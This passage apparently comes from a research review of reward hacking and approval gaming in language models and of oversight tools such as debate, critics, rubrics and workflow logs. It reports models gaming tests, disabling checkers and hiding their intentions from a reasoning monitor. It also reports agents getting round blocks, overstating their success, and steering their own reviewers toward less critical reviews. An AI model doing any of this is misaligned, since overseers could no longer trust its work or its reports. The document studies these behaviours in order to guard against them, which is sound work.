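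The models also changed how they cheated. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to disable the checking program. On HumanEval, models wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. This suggests that they had learned something more general than one trick. But both tasks involved code and visible tests, so the result does not show that the models would exaggerate in an essay. Khalifa and colleagues say whether cheating spreads beyond code remains an open question.

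Yudelson and Ivanov tested a wider range of tasks and found uneven results. Their trained models cheated more often at chess and on impossible coding problems. In a task that measured how quickly a program ran, one model did the long calculations before the timer started, which the researchers had not expected. In a maze task, a model seldom looked at the file that calculated its score, but exploited it when it did.

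A general drive to win reward should have led the models to search for such openings everywhere, so Yudelson and Ivanov think the models instead learned a collection of methods and a mild preference for using them. But the models cheated more on some tasks unrelated to software, so their habits were not completely separate. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might have produced a more consistent drive.

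Whether gaming spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

### Signs of selective gaming

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. In a 2025 experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another's written reasoning on coding tasks. This monitor caught more cheating than one that saw only the other model's actions. But when the researchers also used the monitor's findings in training, the monitored model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and continued to cheat.

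Golechha and colleagues found weaker signs of selective behaviour. They studied an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat, and telling it that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically. They are not confident in the result because the samples were small and they tested only this model and one that had not learned to cheat.

A model can also behave well in only some contexts even if it has no expectation about being caught. Anthropic's RLHF training may have taught its models to behave well in chats without changing their habits elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common corrective measures can hide misbehaviour, which then reappears when the context contains certain triggers.

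Distinguishing a context-dependent habit from an expectation about the evaluator requires keeping the task the same and changing only what the model believes. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research did something similar with OpenAI's o3. Rogero reports that they trained the model to hold certain beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

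This supports the idea of a general drive, at least a drive to get good grades. On a well-checked task, such a drive would usually lead to honest work, because a right answer gets the best grade. It becomes dangerous when the model finds a way to change the grade itself.

Some AI agents do keep looking for ways round a check. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked some actions on GitHub, a website that hosts code, Qwen agents tried other commands to get round the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other organisations. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on tests. But OpenAI had kept training these models while they were successfully exploiting one of its internal systems, so they already had practice at something similar.

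### The missing experiment

Most of this research starts with exploitable coding tasks, because researchers can easily tell when a program has cheated, and then looks for misbehaviour elsewhere. But the main concern about approval gaming is that it will spread in the opposite direction, from advice and essays that evaluators judge poorly to work that they can check well. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* and *School of Reward Hacks* offer some evidence about whether gaming spreads from prose tasks, but neither measured its effect on work that was soundly checked.

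A direct experiment would train two copies of a model to write advice on questions whose answers the researchers knew. The researchers would reward one copy for being right and the other for convincing hurried readers. Both copies would then do the same coding tasks, all with thorough tests, but on half of the tasks the researchers would tell them that nobody planned to run the tests. If the copy trained to convince readers cheated more than the other on both halves of the tasks, that would support a general drive. If it cheated more only when it thought nobody would run the tests, that would support selective gaming. If the two copies behaved alike, the habit probably had not spread beyond writing advice.

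The researchers would also need to count failed attempts to cheat. If they counted only wrong programs that passed the tests, a model with a strong tendency to cheat could look honest because good tests caught its attempts.

### One researcher's experience with Claude

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives the most detailed account of how such behaviour appears in everyday use. In April 2026, Greenblatt described models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that skipped the harder parts of large projects and still reported success.

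In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility, but when Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it had not.

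The models often answered such direct questions truthfully, but they seldom volunteered bad news. One showed a sample from a dataset it had built but didn't mention that the questions gave away part of the answers. When asked whether it saw any problems, it identified the flaw at once. A confident report could also mislead other models that Greenblatt used as reviewers, sometimes even after he had told them what kind of cheating to look for.

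Greenblatt hypothesizes that training has produced "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well. He thinks it comes from a mixture of habits that worked in training, not from one coherent goal or a plan to sabotage the work. He suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks.

His examples suggest one way this tendency could reach checked work. The models tended to avoid testing whether a whole program worked and instead used narrow tests that they were likely to pass. When an AI system writes its own tests, even an easily checked task can therefore go without a proper check.

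But either hypothesis could explain the overall pattern. Greenblatt saw most of the problems on long, difficult tasks that were hard to check, and expects far fewer on ordinary programming. A general drive to appear successful would produce this pattern, because on well-checked tasks a model has to succeed to appear successful. Separate habits would also produce it if developers graded the hard tasks badly and the easy ones well. Some of the failures may also have been honest mistakes that the models were not capable enough to notice.

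Greenblatt's account draws on his own observations as an expert user and on other people's impressions. He did not measure how often problems occurred across a representative sample of work. He often ran the models unsupervised for long periods, on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and acknowledged that this made problems more common and more visible. He was also unsure how Opus 4.6 compared with its predecessor. It left fewer tasks badly incomplete but cheated more, perhaps because he had started giving it harder tasks.

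Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These forecasts apply to work that is as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree.

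The forecasts run until April 2027, and the evidence so far does not settle them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, according to Anthropic figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* recorded no cheating by the later Claude Opus 5.5, but it used different tasks, so the two results do not show that Anthropic has fixed the problem. Rogero reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its main set of software tasks. Transluce's August report, which found frequent overselling in real coding sessions, also gives little sign of improvement. None of these results comes from the long, hard-to-check projects that prompted the forecasts.

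### Whether honesty and skill carry over

Good behaviour might spread as well. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that training on a widening range of tasks would produce abilities that carry over to others. In Bowkis and colleagues' account of the argument, most of the training tasks would be checkable, but the improvement would extend to work without clear criteria. A model that learned to reason carefully about mathematics, code and science might then reason carefully about strategy too.

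Models' success at writing is weak evidence for this, because people judge writing reliably enough for developers to train models on it directly.

Bowkis and colleagues mainly object that nobody can directly measure success on tasks that people judge badly. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another AI system is honest. They cannot easily tell which designs are good, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The model may become excellent at predicting the results, but if the tests do not measure honesty well, its predictions will not reveal the problem. To find out whether the skill carried over to designing experiments, the developers would need a good way to judge the designs, and they used a substitute because they didn't have one.

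Bowkis and colleagues think researchers could either learn enough about how training generalises to predict when a skill will carry over, or find better ways to evaluate the difficult task itself. Their proposed tests on completed research projects could show whether skill carries over to difficult judgements in general, though the result might not hold for questions no human has yet answered.

The objection concerns only what developers can know, so a model might still carry good judgement over to strategy advice even if nobody could prove it. But a company deciding whether to rely on that advice would have little evidence to tell the model apart from one that had only learned to sound careful.

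Greater skill would not necessarily make an AI system more honest either. In the earlier example of strategy advice, faking won 65% approval. If training on other tasks raised the adviser's chance of being right from 40% to 70%, its honest attempts would win only 64%, so further training on the client's approval would still favour faking. For the adviser to stay honest, honesty would also have to carry over from those other tasks and be strong enough to withstand the further training.

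There is some evidence that honesty carries over between similar tasks. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised cheating on the arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to as low as 15%. The results are less encouraging when the tasks differ more. Besides Anthropic's difficulty in extending good behaviour from chats to complex tasks, Jose and Stastny cite OpenAI research in which models read documents about good behaviour during training. The models did better in situations like those in the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training in reasoning.

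Wider generalisation could spread both good and bad behaviour across tasks. If Yudelson and Ivanov are right that models mostly learn collections of methods suited to particular settings, a model that gives dishonest advice is less likely to become dishonest when programming, but training it to program honestly also does less to make its advice honest. If models instead learn broad traits, good training on checkable tasks could improve behaviour much more widely, and a few badly graded tasks could do much wider damage. Greenblatt thinks that general methods for extending good behaviour would probably solve most of the problem if models were not scheming, but by default would do little if they were.

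## Tools that make hard tasks easier to check

Good behaviour on checked work may not carry over to unchecked work, so developers also try to make more work checkable. Researchers call this scalable oversight when the aim is to help weaker evaluators judge the work of stronger systems. The main tools reduce the effort needed for different parts of checking.

| Tool | What goes in | What the evaluator gets back | What gets cheaper | What remains |
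|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal translation | A prose proof | A version that a computer can check | Checking each step | Confirming that the formal statement is the intended one |
| Source search | The claims in a report | A passage for or against each claim | Finding the evidence | Judging the source and noticing omissions |
| Model-written critique | Almost any output | A list of suspected faults | Finding errors | Deciding which objections are sound |
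| Debate | A disputed answer | Arguments from both sides | Learning enough to judge | Deciding which side is right |
| Rubric | An output and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | Deciding what to look for | Judging whatever the list leaves out |
| Code and logs | A paper and the records of the work | An account of what the author did | Reconstructing the work | Deciding what the results mean |

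### Proofs and sources

Translating a prose proof into Lean lets a computer check the steps, so an expert has to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem. These may fit on a page even when the proof is hundreds of pages long.

A failed translation into formal language is weak evidence against a proof, because the translator may have been unable to formalise a correct step. An evaluator who accepts only formal proofs will therefore reject some correct work, but will be much harder to fool.

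Searching for a source for each claim gives less certainty but works on ordinary prose. In the earlier example of a report with 20 claims, checking every source took more than three and a half hours. If a program found the relevant passages and the reader needed two minutes to compare each with its claim, checking would take 40 minutes. The reader would still have to decide whether the sources were reliable and whether the 20 claims, even if all true, supported the conclusion.

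Authors can also link their claims to the evidence themselves. *Scientist One*, from Google Research, describes a system that keeps a trail from every claim in a paper to its evidence while it does the research. Its audit of 60 papers from four systems found at least one kind of broken trail in every comparison system.

### Choosing which claims to check

Readers who can't check everything benefit from knowing which passages to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes a long AI-written answer and returns a ranked list of doubtful passages. For each passage, it suggests what might be wrong and how to check.

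In a study of U-Lens, 18 people each prepared two answers for a teammate, with only five checks per answer. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw a label on every sentence that rated its support as low, medium or high. With the labels, they used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on claims that turned out to be sound, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished sooner with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29, and a check against Wikipedia took about three minutes instead of four.

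Their verdicts did not clearly improve. Participants judged 72.5% of the checked claims correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Nearly every claim they checked with U-Lens contained an error, yet they misjudged more than a quarter of them. U-Lens made suspicious claims easier to find, but participants still had to read and understand the evidence.

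Six participants also said that the tool broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. That would be a serious weakness against a system trained to get past the tool, because the system's remaining errors would be in the text that U-Lens left unmarked. Mei and colleagues did not test this case. They also chose answers with a moderate number of errors, so a list of suspected errors was always useful.

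### What experts do with a critique

A critique argues that something is wrong, which goes further than listing doubtful passages. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), three AI agents watch a teaching video, score it on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing, and give reasons for the scores. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and comments and could change their ratings.

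The AI caught some faults that the experts had missed. One video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it.

On a five-point scale, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's comments. But the researcher who decided the correct scores had also seen those comments. Measured against the experts' own original consensus, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10. Part of the gain may also have come from practice, because no group rated the videos twice without AI help.

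Dong and colleagues also replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. The experts disagreed with 44% of these errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. The conditions favoured catching errors, because the instructions warned the experts that the AI could be wrong.

Experts seldom changed their own scores after noticing an error in the AI's score. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Because the experts had formed their own view first, keeping a rating is often the right response to a bad critique, but it misses a chance to fix a wrong rating when the critique is right. An organisation that recorded only the final ratings would also lose the experts' doubts about the AI, which Dong and colleagues suggest using to decide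 what to check again.

### Training against a critic

Critics can also take part in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. Rewards rose throughout, but accuracy eventually fell because the model was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept.

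In the other version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. The solution's author earned a reward of r, the share of the judge's eight votes that went to the solution, and the critic earned 1 − r. The author therefore lost reward whenever the critic could show the judge a real flaw.

The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

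The critic needed a limit of 150 words or fewer. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and others in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critic can gain approval without being right, so the judge has to guard against being misled by the critique as well as by the work it criticises.

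### Debate with human judges

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Early results from debate were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading questions from QuALITY. Later experiments had more success when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but much less when the judge and debaters had the same information. Palod and colleagues tested a related method, presenting arguments for and against an answer, but its small benefit could have been due to chance.

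A larger experiment is more encouraging. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a series of tests on unfamiliar scientific topics. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, in three turns each of at most 100 words.

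Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left them wrong more than two times in five. When judges could instead question a single model that argued for one answer, their accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate judges started lower, so they had more room to improve, and the two groups finished only about nine points apart. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

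AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help either. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of dissimilar judges.

Carro and colleagues also cite research by Elasky and others in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate is therefore most promising where one side knows something and can show it to the judge, and less helpful on a question that neither debater can answer.

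### Evidence that does not split into steps

Debate works best on an argument that depends on a chain of steps. If one step is false, a critic can point to it, and the judge only has to settle that step. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much evidence about the safety of AI systems instead consists of many uncertain findings, whose combined weight depends on how much they share the same weaknesses.

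In the earlier example of ten studies, a shared assumption raised the chance that all ten were wrong from one in ten billion to at least one in ten. A critic can object that such studies are related, but even a judge who agrees still has to decide how closely. No single step is false, so the critic has no specific error to point to.

Some of the smaller questions also need judgement, for example how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting up the work is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole. It is an open question how often they do in safety research.

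Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would leave people with less to read and fewer hidden connections to consider. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much information the new studies had kept. If an agent instead picked out the few existing studies that matter most, an evaluator would have to trust its selection. The prediction test measures only how well the new studies summarise the old ones, because the second agent could succeed even if the original conclusions were wrong.

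### Rubrics on long work

A rubric saves an evaluator from deciding what to look for, and a model can apply it cheaply. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 judgements of whether a piece of work met a single criterion. Each piece was either a research report (about 7,100 tokens on average) or a record of a coding session, including every command and its result (about 49,400 tokens on average).

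Each judge's score was the average of two rates, the share of met criteria it recognised as met and the share of unmet criteria it recognised as unmet. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and human annotators scored 94.5%. On coding sessions, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, and human annotators scored 90.5%. The best models were therefore about as reliable as people.

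Small error rates add up over a whole rubric. If a judge is right on 89.4% of criteria and its errors are independent, it has only about a one-in-three chance of getting every item right on a ten-item rubric.

Judges mainly erred by accepting work that met only part of a criterion or by demanding something the criterion did not mention. In one simplified case, the criterion was that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to give out a secret key but mentioned the hidden rule as its reason, and the judge passed it because the key had stayed secret.

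Having a judge assess four or five criteria at once on a coding session saves money, but it made every model tested less accurate, often by ten points or more. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict helped a little, but could not correct errors the judge made every time. Judges from different companies tended to make different errors, with an average overlap of only 16% to 21% among three leading models. An evaluator might therefore learn more by asking a second model than by asking the first one again, though Peng and colleagues did not measure how much this would help.

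These scores also depend on good criteria. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were too vague or impossible to check, but an evaluator writing a rubric for strategy advice would lose much of what matters by removing the vague criteria.

Lawyers' judgements of legal documents show how much a rubric can miss. Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' overall ranking of the documents for each task with the intended order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Rankings from direct comparisons scored 0.91 and those from rubrics scored 0.15, and AI judges showed the same pattern. Rubrics work better when they cover most of what matters, as when a marking scheme helped ProofGrader score proofs. Training a model against a rubric can also encourage it to write longer answers and neglect other qualities.

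### Access to code and logs

A finished paper reports what its author chose to include. Liu and colleagues, who model peer review, describe a test of The AI Scientist, an automated researcher, in which five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven papers it still produced contained wrong or invented numbers. A reader with the records could find such errors by comparing the numbers in the paper with the program's output.

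Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much workflow records help an auditor find flaws in AI-written research. They collected projects with and without four kinds of flaw, such as testing a method on the data used to develop it. An auditor who saw only the manuscript was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the workflow records, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

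The study's preprint, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), gives lower figures, 51.4% and 74.0%, but breaks them down. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and half of the 800 cases contained a flaw.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawed projects passed as sound | 53.0% | 21.7% |
| Sound projects flagged as flawed | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy on data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
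| Accuracy on selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Selective reporting is hard to see in a paper because the paper leaves out the experiments that would reveal it. Luo and colleagues gave one system five candidate results to choose from. When the candidate with the worst training record had the best test score, the system chose it 49% of the time, and a paper reporting only that candidate would look sound.

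The main drawback is false alarms. If one project in ten has a flaw, an auditor with the error rates reported in the preprint would flag about 78 flawed projects and 270 sound ones in every 1,000. Someone would have to examine all 348 flagged projects, fewer than a quarter of which would be flawed.

A system trained to satisfy auditors might also learn to leave out of its logs any steps that would reveal problems, as OpenAI's model learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws themselves and altered the logs to match, so those logs did contain the evidence. Logs are safer when a separate program records them automatically and the system under audit cannot edit them.

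Liu and colleagues propose paying independent researchers to reproduce or refute particular claims, with a forecasting market to identify which claims most need checking. This would add evidence that the original author does not control. Nobody has tested the complete scheme, and it would not suit ideas that can't be tested soon.

### A strategy memo in four parts

In an invented example, a bicycle maker asks an AI adviser whether to start selling abroad, and the adviser writes a memo recommending it. An evaluator can divide the memo into arithmetic, sourced facts, a forecast and a final judgement.

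The arithmetic takes almost no effort to check in a spreadsheet. Entering the market costs €6 million, and each bicycle brings in €200 before that cost, so selling 80,000 would bring in €16 million and leave a profit of €10 million.

The memo also gives a dozen facts, including import duties, rivals' prices and last year's sales. Checking them might take 24 minutes with a program that finds the sources.

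The forecast is a 70% chance of selling 80,000 bicycles within five years, which would earn the company €10 million. If the plan fails, the company sells almost nothing and loses its €6 million. On average, the plan should earn 0.7 × €10 million − 0.3 × €6 million = €5.2 million. The client cannot check the 70% today, but it can look at the adviser's record on short-range forecasts and ask other forecasters for their own estimates. It can also ask for early milestones, such as sales in the first six months, which would at least show when to pull out.

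Suppose the true chance is 30%. The plan would then lose €1.2 million on average, and the adviser has made it look profitable by exaggerating one number. The adviser's arithmetic and sources would still pass every check. Better forecasting tools would leave less room to exaggerate, but if the adviser could still overstate the chance by ten points without being caught, it would say 40%, and the plan would appear to earn €0.4 million.

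An adviser whose forecast is honest can still mislead the client in the final judgement. Suppose 40% is the true chance, so the plan is worth €0.4 million, but spending the same money on the company's existing factory would be worth €2 million. If the memo leaves out the factory, every sentence in it can be true and the advice still bad. A critic might point out the omission, and the client could confirm it in seconds. The adviser and the critic would then disagree about how much the factory investment was worth, which is another forecast, and about how much risk the company should take, which depends partly on what its owners want.

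The tools may improve the adviser's incentives only temporarily. In the earlier advice example, faking won more approval than trying unless the adviser's honest attempts were right more than 75% of the time. Suppose the tools raise the client's approval of right answers to 75%, and lower it to 45% for honest mistakes and 55% for fakes. The break-even point falls to 33%, so an adviser whose honest attempts are right 40% of the time now does better by trying. But if further training teaches it to fake only the forecast and the judgement, approval of its fakes might climb back to 65%. The break-even point would then rise to 67%, and the same adviser would again do better by faking.

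Even then, the tools would have made faking harder, because the adviser would have to get the arithmetic and the facts right. The client would also have more reliable facts on which to base its own decision. But a client who has seen every figure pass its check may trust the recommendation more, even though no check tested the recommendation itself.

### What has moved since 2023

Checking has improved most for mathematical proofs, from formal proofs of some olympiad problems in 2024 to a Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in 2026. For code, tests still miss the same kinds of problems they missed in 2023, but model judges can now review long coding sessions against specific criteria about as reliably as people.

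Factual answers have also become easier to check, since programs can match references in bulk and direct readers to doubtful claims. These tools help less with long essays, because they reveal little about the argument connecting the claims or the evidence the author left out.

Finished research papers have become easier to check where authors share their code and logs, but research proposals haven't, because the work hasn't been done yet, so there are no logs.

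Developers can now automatically collect and score large numbers of forecasts about the next day or week, but a forecast for 2031 is still as hard to check as a five-year forecast was in 2023.

Tools have helped least with checking strategy advice. The bicycle maker can check the memo's figures and sources in under half an hour, but no tool tested so far would let it determine whether to go abroad.

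## One capability threshold or a boundary in each domain

If approval gaming began at one level of capability, developers could test for that level and prepare for every kind of task at once. If each domain has its own boundary, they have to test each domain separately. A system may have just begun to gain from giving advice that only looks right, even though it no longer gains from doing the same with code.

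### What a single threshold would require

Whether faking pays depends on how persuasive the system is, how competent it is and how well the evaluator judges. In the break-even model, if a fake and an honest attempt take equal effort, faking pays when

aF > aW + p(aR − aW)

As a system becomes more capable, its chance of being right (p) and the approval its fakes receive (aF) both tend to rise. If there were a single threshold, the left side would overtake the right at the same level of general capability on every task.

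No single threshold can cover every task, because a sound proof checker never approves a fake proof, however capable the system becomes. A shared threshold is more plausible for work judged by people or fallible models, but those evaluators differ too. In the earlier examples, the tests for code were much better than the advice client at telling right answers from honest mistakes. Code and advice would reach break-even together only if differences in persuasion and competence happened to offset the tests' advantage, or if some common cause moved them all.

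### An interval for code

The table follows a system through three stages of capability, again with invented numbers. The evaluators are the same at each stage. They approve 98% of correct programs and 10% of honestly wrong ones. For advice, the rates are 70% and 50%.

| Task and system | Chance of being right (p) | Honest attempts approved | Fakes approved (aF) | What earns more approval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
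| Code, weak system | 5% | 14% | 10% | Honest attempt |
| Code, middling system | 20% | 28% | 30% | Fake |
| Code, strong system | 80% | 80% | 50% | Honest attempt |
| Advice, weak system | 10% | 52% | 50% | Honest attempt |
| Advice, middling system | 40% | 58% | 65% | Fake |
| Advice, strong system | 80% | 66% | 75% | Fake |

The weak system seldom writes a correct program, but its fakes are too crude to pass more often than its honest attempts. The middling system gains slightly by faking. The strong system is better still at faking, but its honest programs pass so often that faking gains it nothing. If p and aF change linearly between the stages, faking code helps only while the chance of being right is between about 15% and 24%.

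For advice, faking becomes the better strategy at about 17% and remains so at the last stage. By then the client approves 75% of faked answers but only 70% of right ones, so even an adviser who was always right would win approval more often by faking.

The two tasks differ because approval depends much more on competence when it comes from the tests than when it comes from the client. Each extra percentage point in the chance of being right adds 0.88 points of approval from the tests and 0.20 from the client. Fake advice therefore gains approval faster than honest advice whenever it gains more than 0.20 points for each percentage point added to the adviser's chance of being right.

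The interval for advice can also end. If approval of fakes levelled off at 65%, honest advice would again get more approval than fakes once the adviser was right more than 75% of the time. The interval could also end if the client got better at judging. If the client approved 85% of right answers and 45% of honest mistakes, the strong system's honest advice would get 77% approval, slightly more than its fakes.

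These intervals apply to tasks of a fixed difficulty, but people tend to give more capable systems harder work. A system that no longer gains from faking short scripts may start to gain from faking parts of a large project. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, noted that misbehaviour was more common near the limits of the models' abilities and guessed that this would remain true of later models.

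### Skill that rises and levels off

The invented numbers assume that persuasion and competence grow at different rates in different domains. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured something similar by having language models play games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. In their model, skill at a task, E, depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

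E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, a player has too little general ability to play at all, like a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, more ability adds no skill, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

Skill and general ability are both Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

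P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Separate boundaries could arise if α differs between domains. Suppose an evaluator is rated 1,200 for both advice and code. A system's skill at fooling evaluators starts at 1,000 in both domains and, once its general ability passes 1,000, rises by α points for each further point of general ability. If α is 1 for advice, the system matches the evaluator at a general ability of 1,200. If α is 0.25 for code, it matches the evaluator only at 1,800. If its skill at faking code levels off at 1,100, it never matches the evaluator, and its fakes succeed at most 36% of the time.

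In Engels and colleagues' version of debate, the judge saw the transcript of three rounds but no source text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. Two other question sets gave similar results. On a fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, general ability made little difference in either role. The effect of general ability can therefore vary even between question sets judged in the same way.

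The debaters did not improve, which is encouraging for debate, but their persuasive skill may still have been growing. If two opponents both become more persuasive, neither gains an advantage. An adviser writing to a client usually has no opponent to offset such gains.

The slopes also differed between games. In three of the four, the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than its opponent's, and in the other the opponent's rose faster. Engels and colleagues used these slopes to estimate how often weaker models could successfully oversee a system 400 points above them in general ability, if necessary through a chain in which each model oversees the next. The estimate was 51.7% for Debate and 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4% for the other games. A judge who guessed would be right in half of all debates, so the figure for Debate is hardly better than no oversight.

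The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so a 400-point gap is wider than the whole range tested. The ratings also came from votes in Chatbot Arena, so a model could raise its "general ability" rating by becoming more persuasive without becoming more competent. The break-even model depends on the difference between the two. The variation in slopes is better evidence, and it counts against a single threshold.

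### What could move many domains together

General persuasive skill could still bring many boundaries close together. Suppose honest attempts score higher on approval than fakes by three points for legal memos, six for medical advice and ten for history essays. If a system learns to write more convincingly and its fakes gain 12 points in all three domains, they start to win more approval than honest attempts in all three at once.

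Greenblatt's impression is that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing in both reading and programming. But they trained a separate model for each task, so the result does not show that learning to persuade in one domain helps in the other.

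A system could also learn how evaluators behave in general. Hurried lawyers, reviewers and managers share habits, such as checking a few claims and trusting the rest if those are correct. A system that could predict which claims an evaluator would check could be careful only with those, whatever the subject.

An agent may have some control over its evaluators. Greenblatt found that AI systems that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to less critical reviews. He also found that reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because the attempts that cheated and exaggerated looked better while achieving less. If agents arrange most of the checking of their own work, the habit of instructing reviewers in ways that make them less critical could weaken evaluation in many domains at once.

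The third possibility is that gaming spreads. A system might learn to fake good work in domains where faking wins more approval, then also fake it in domains where honest work would still win more. In the experiments on spread, cheating carried over between coding tasks but only unevenly to other work.

The "apparent-success-seeking" that Greenblatt describes is a fairly general tendency, which supports the case for a common threshold. But he also describes a separate problem, which he thinks has partly different causes: models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. He expects the most noticeable faults to improve fairly quickly, because they make the models less useful to paying customers, but he is more doubtful about faults that are hard to measure. If the noticeable faults do improve faster, the boundaries in different domains will move further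 apart.

A common cause can also produce different thresholds in different domains. A 12-point gain for fakes puts them ahead in a domain where honesty led by ten points, but not in one where it led by 30. On this evidence, the most likely pattern is that the boundaries fall close together for prose judged by hurried people, tested code follows a different course, and formal proofs have no such boundary.

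### Competence is already uneven

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are correct, AI systems' chance of being right is rising much faster on work that a computer can check. Honest attempts at that work would soon win more approval than fakes, while faking could remain the better way to win approval on open-ended work for much longer.

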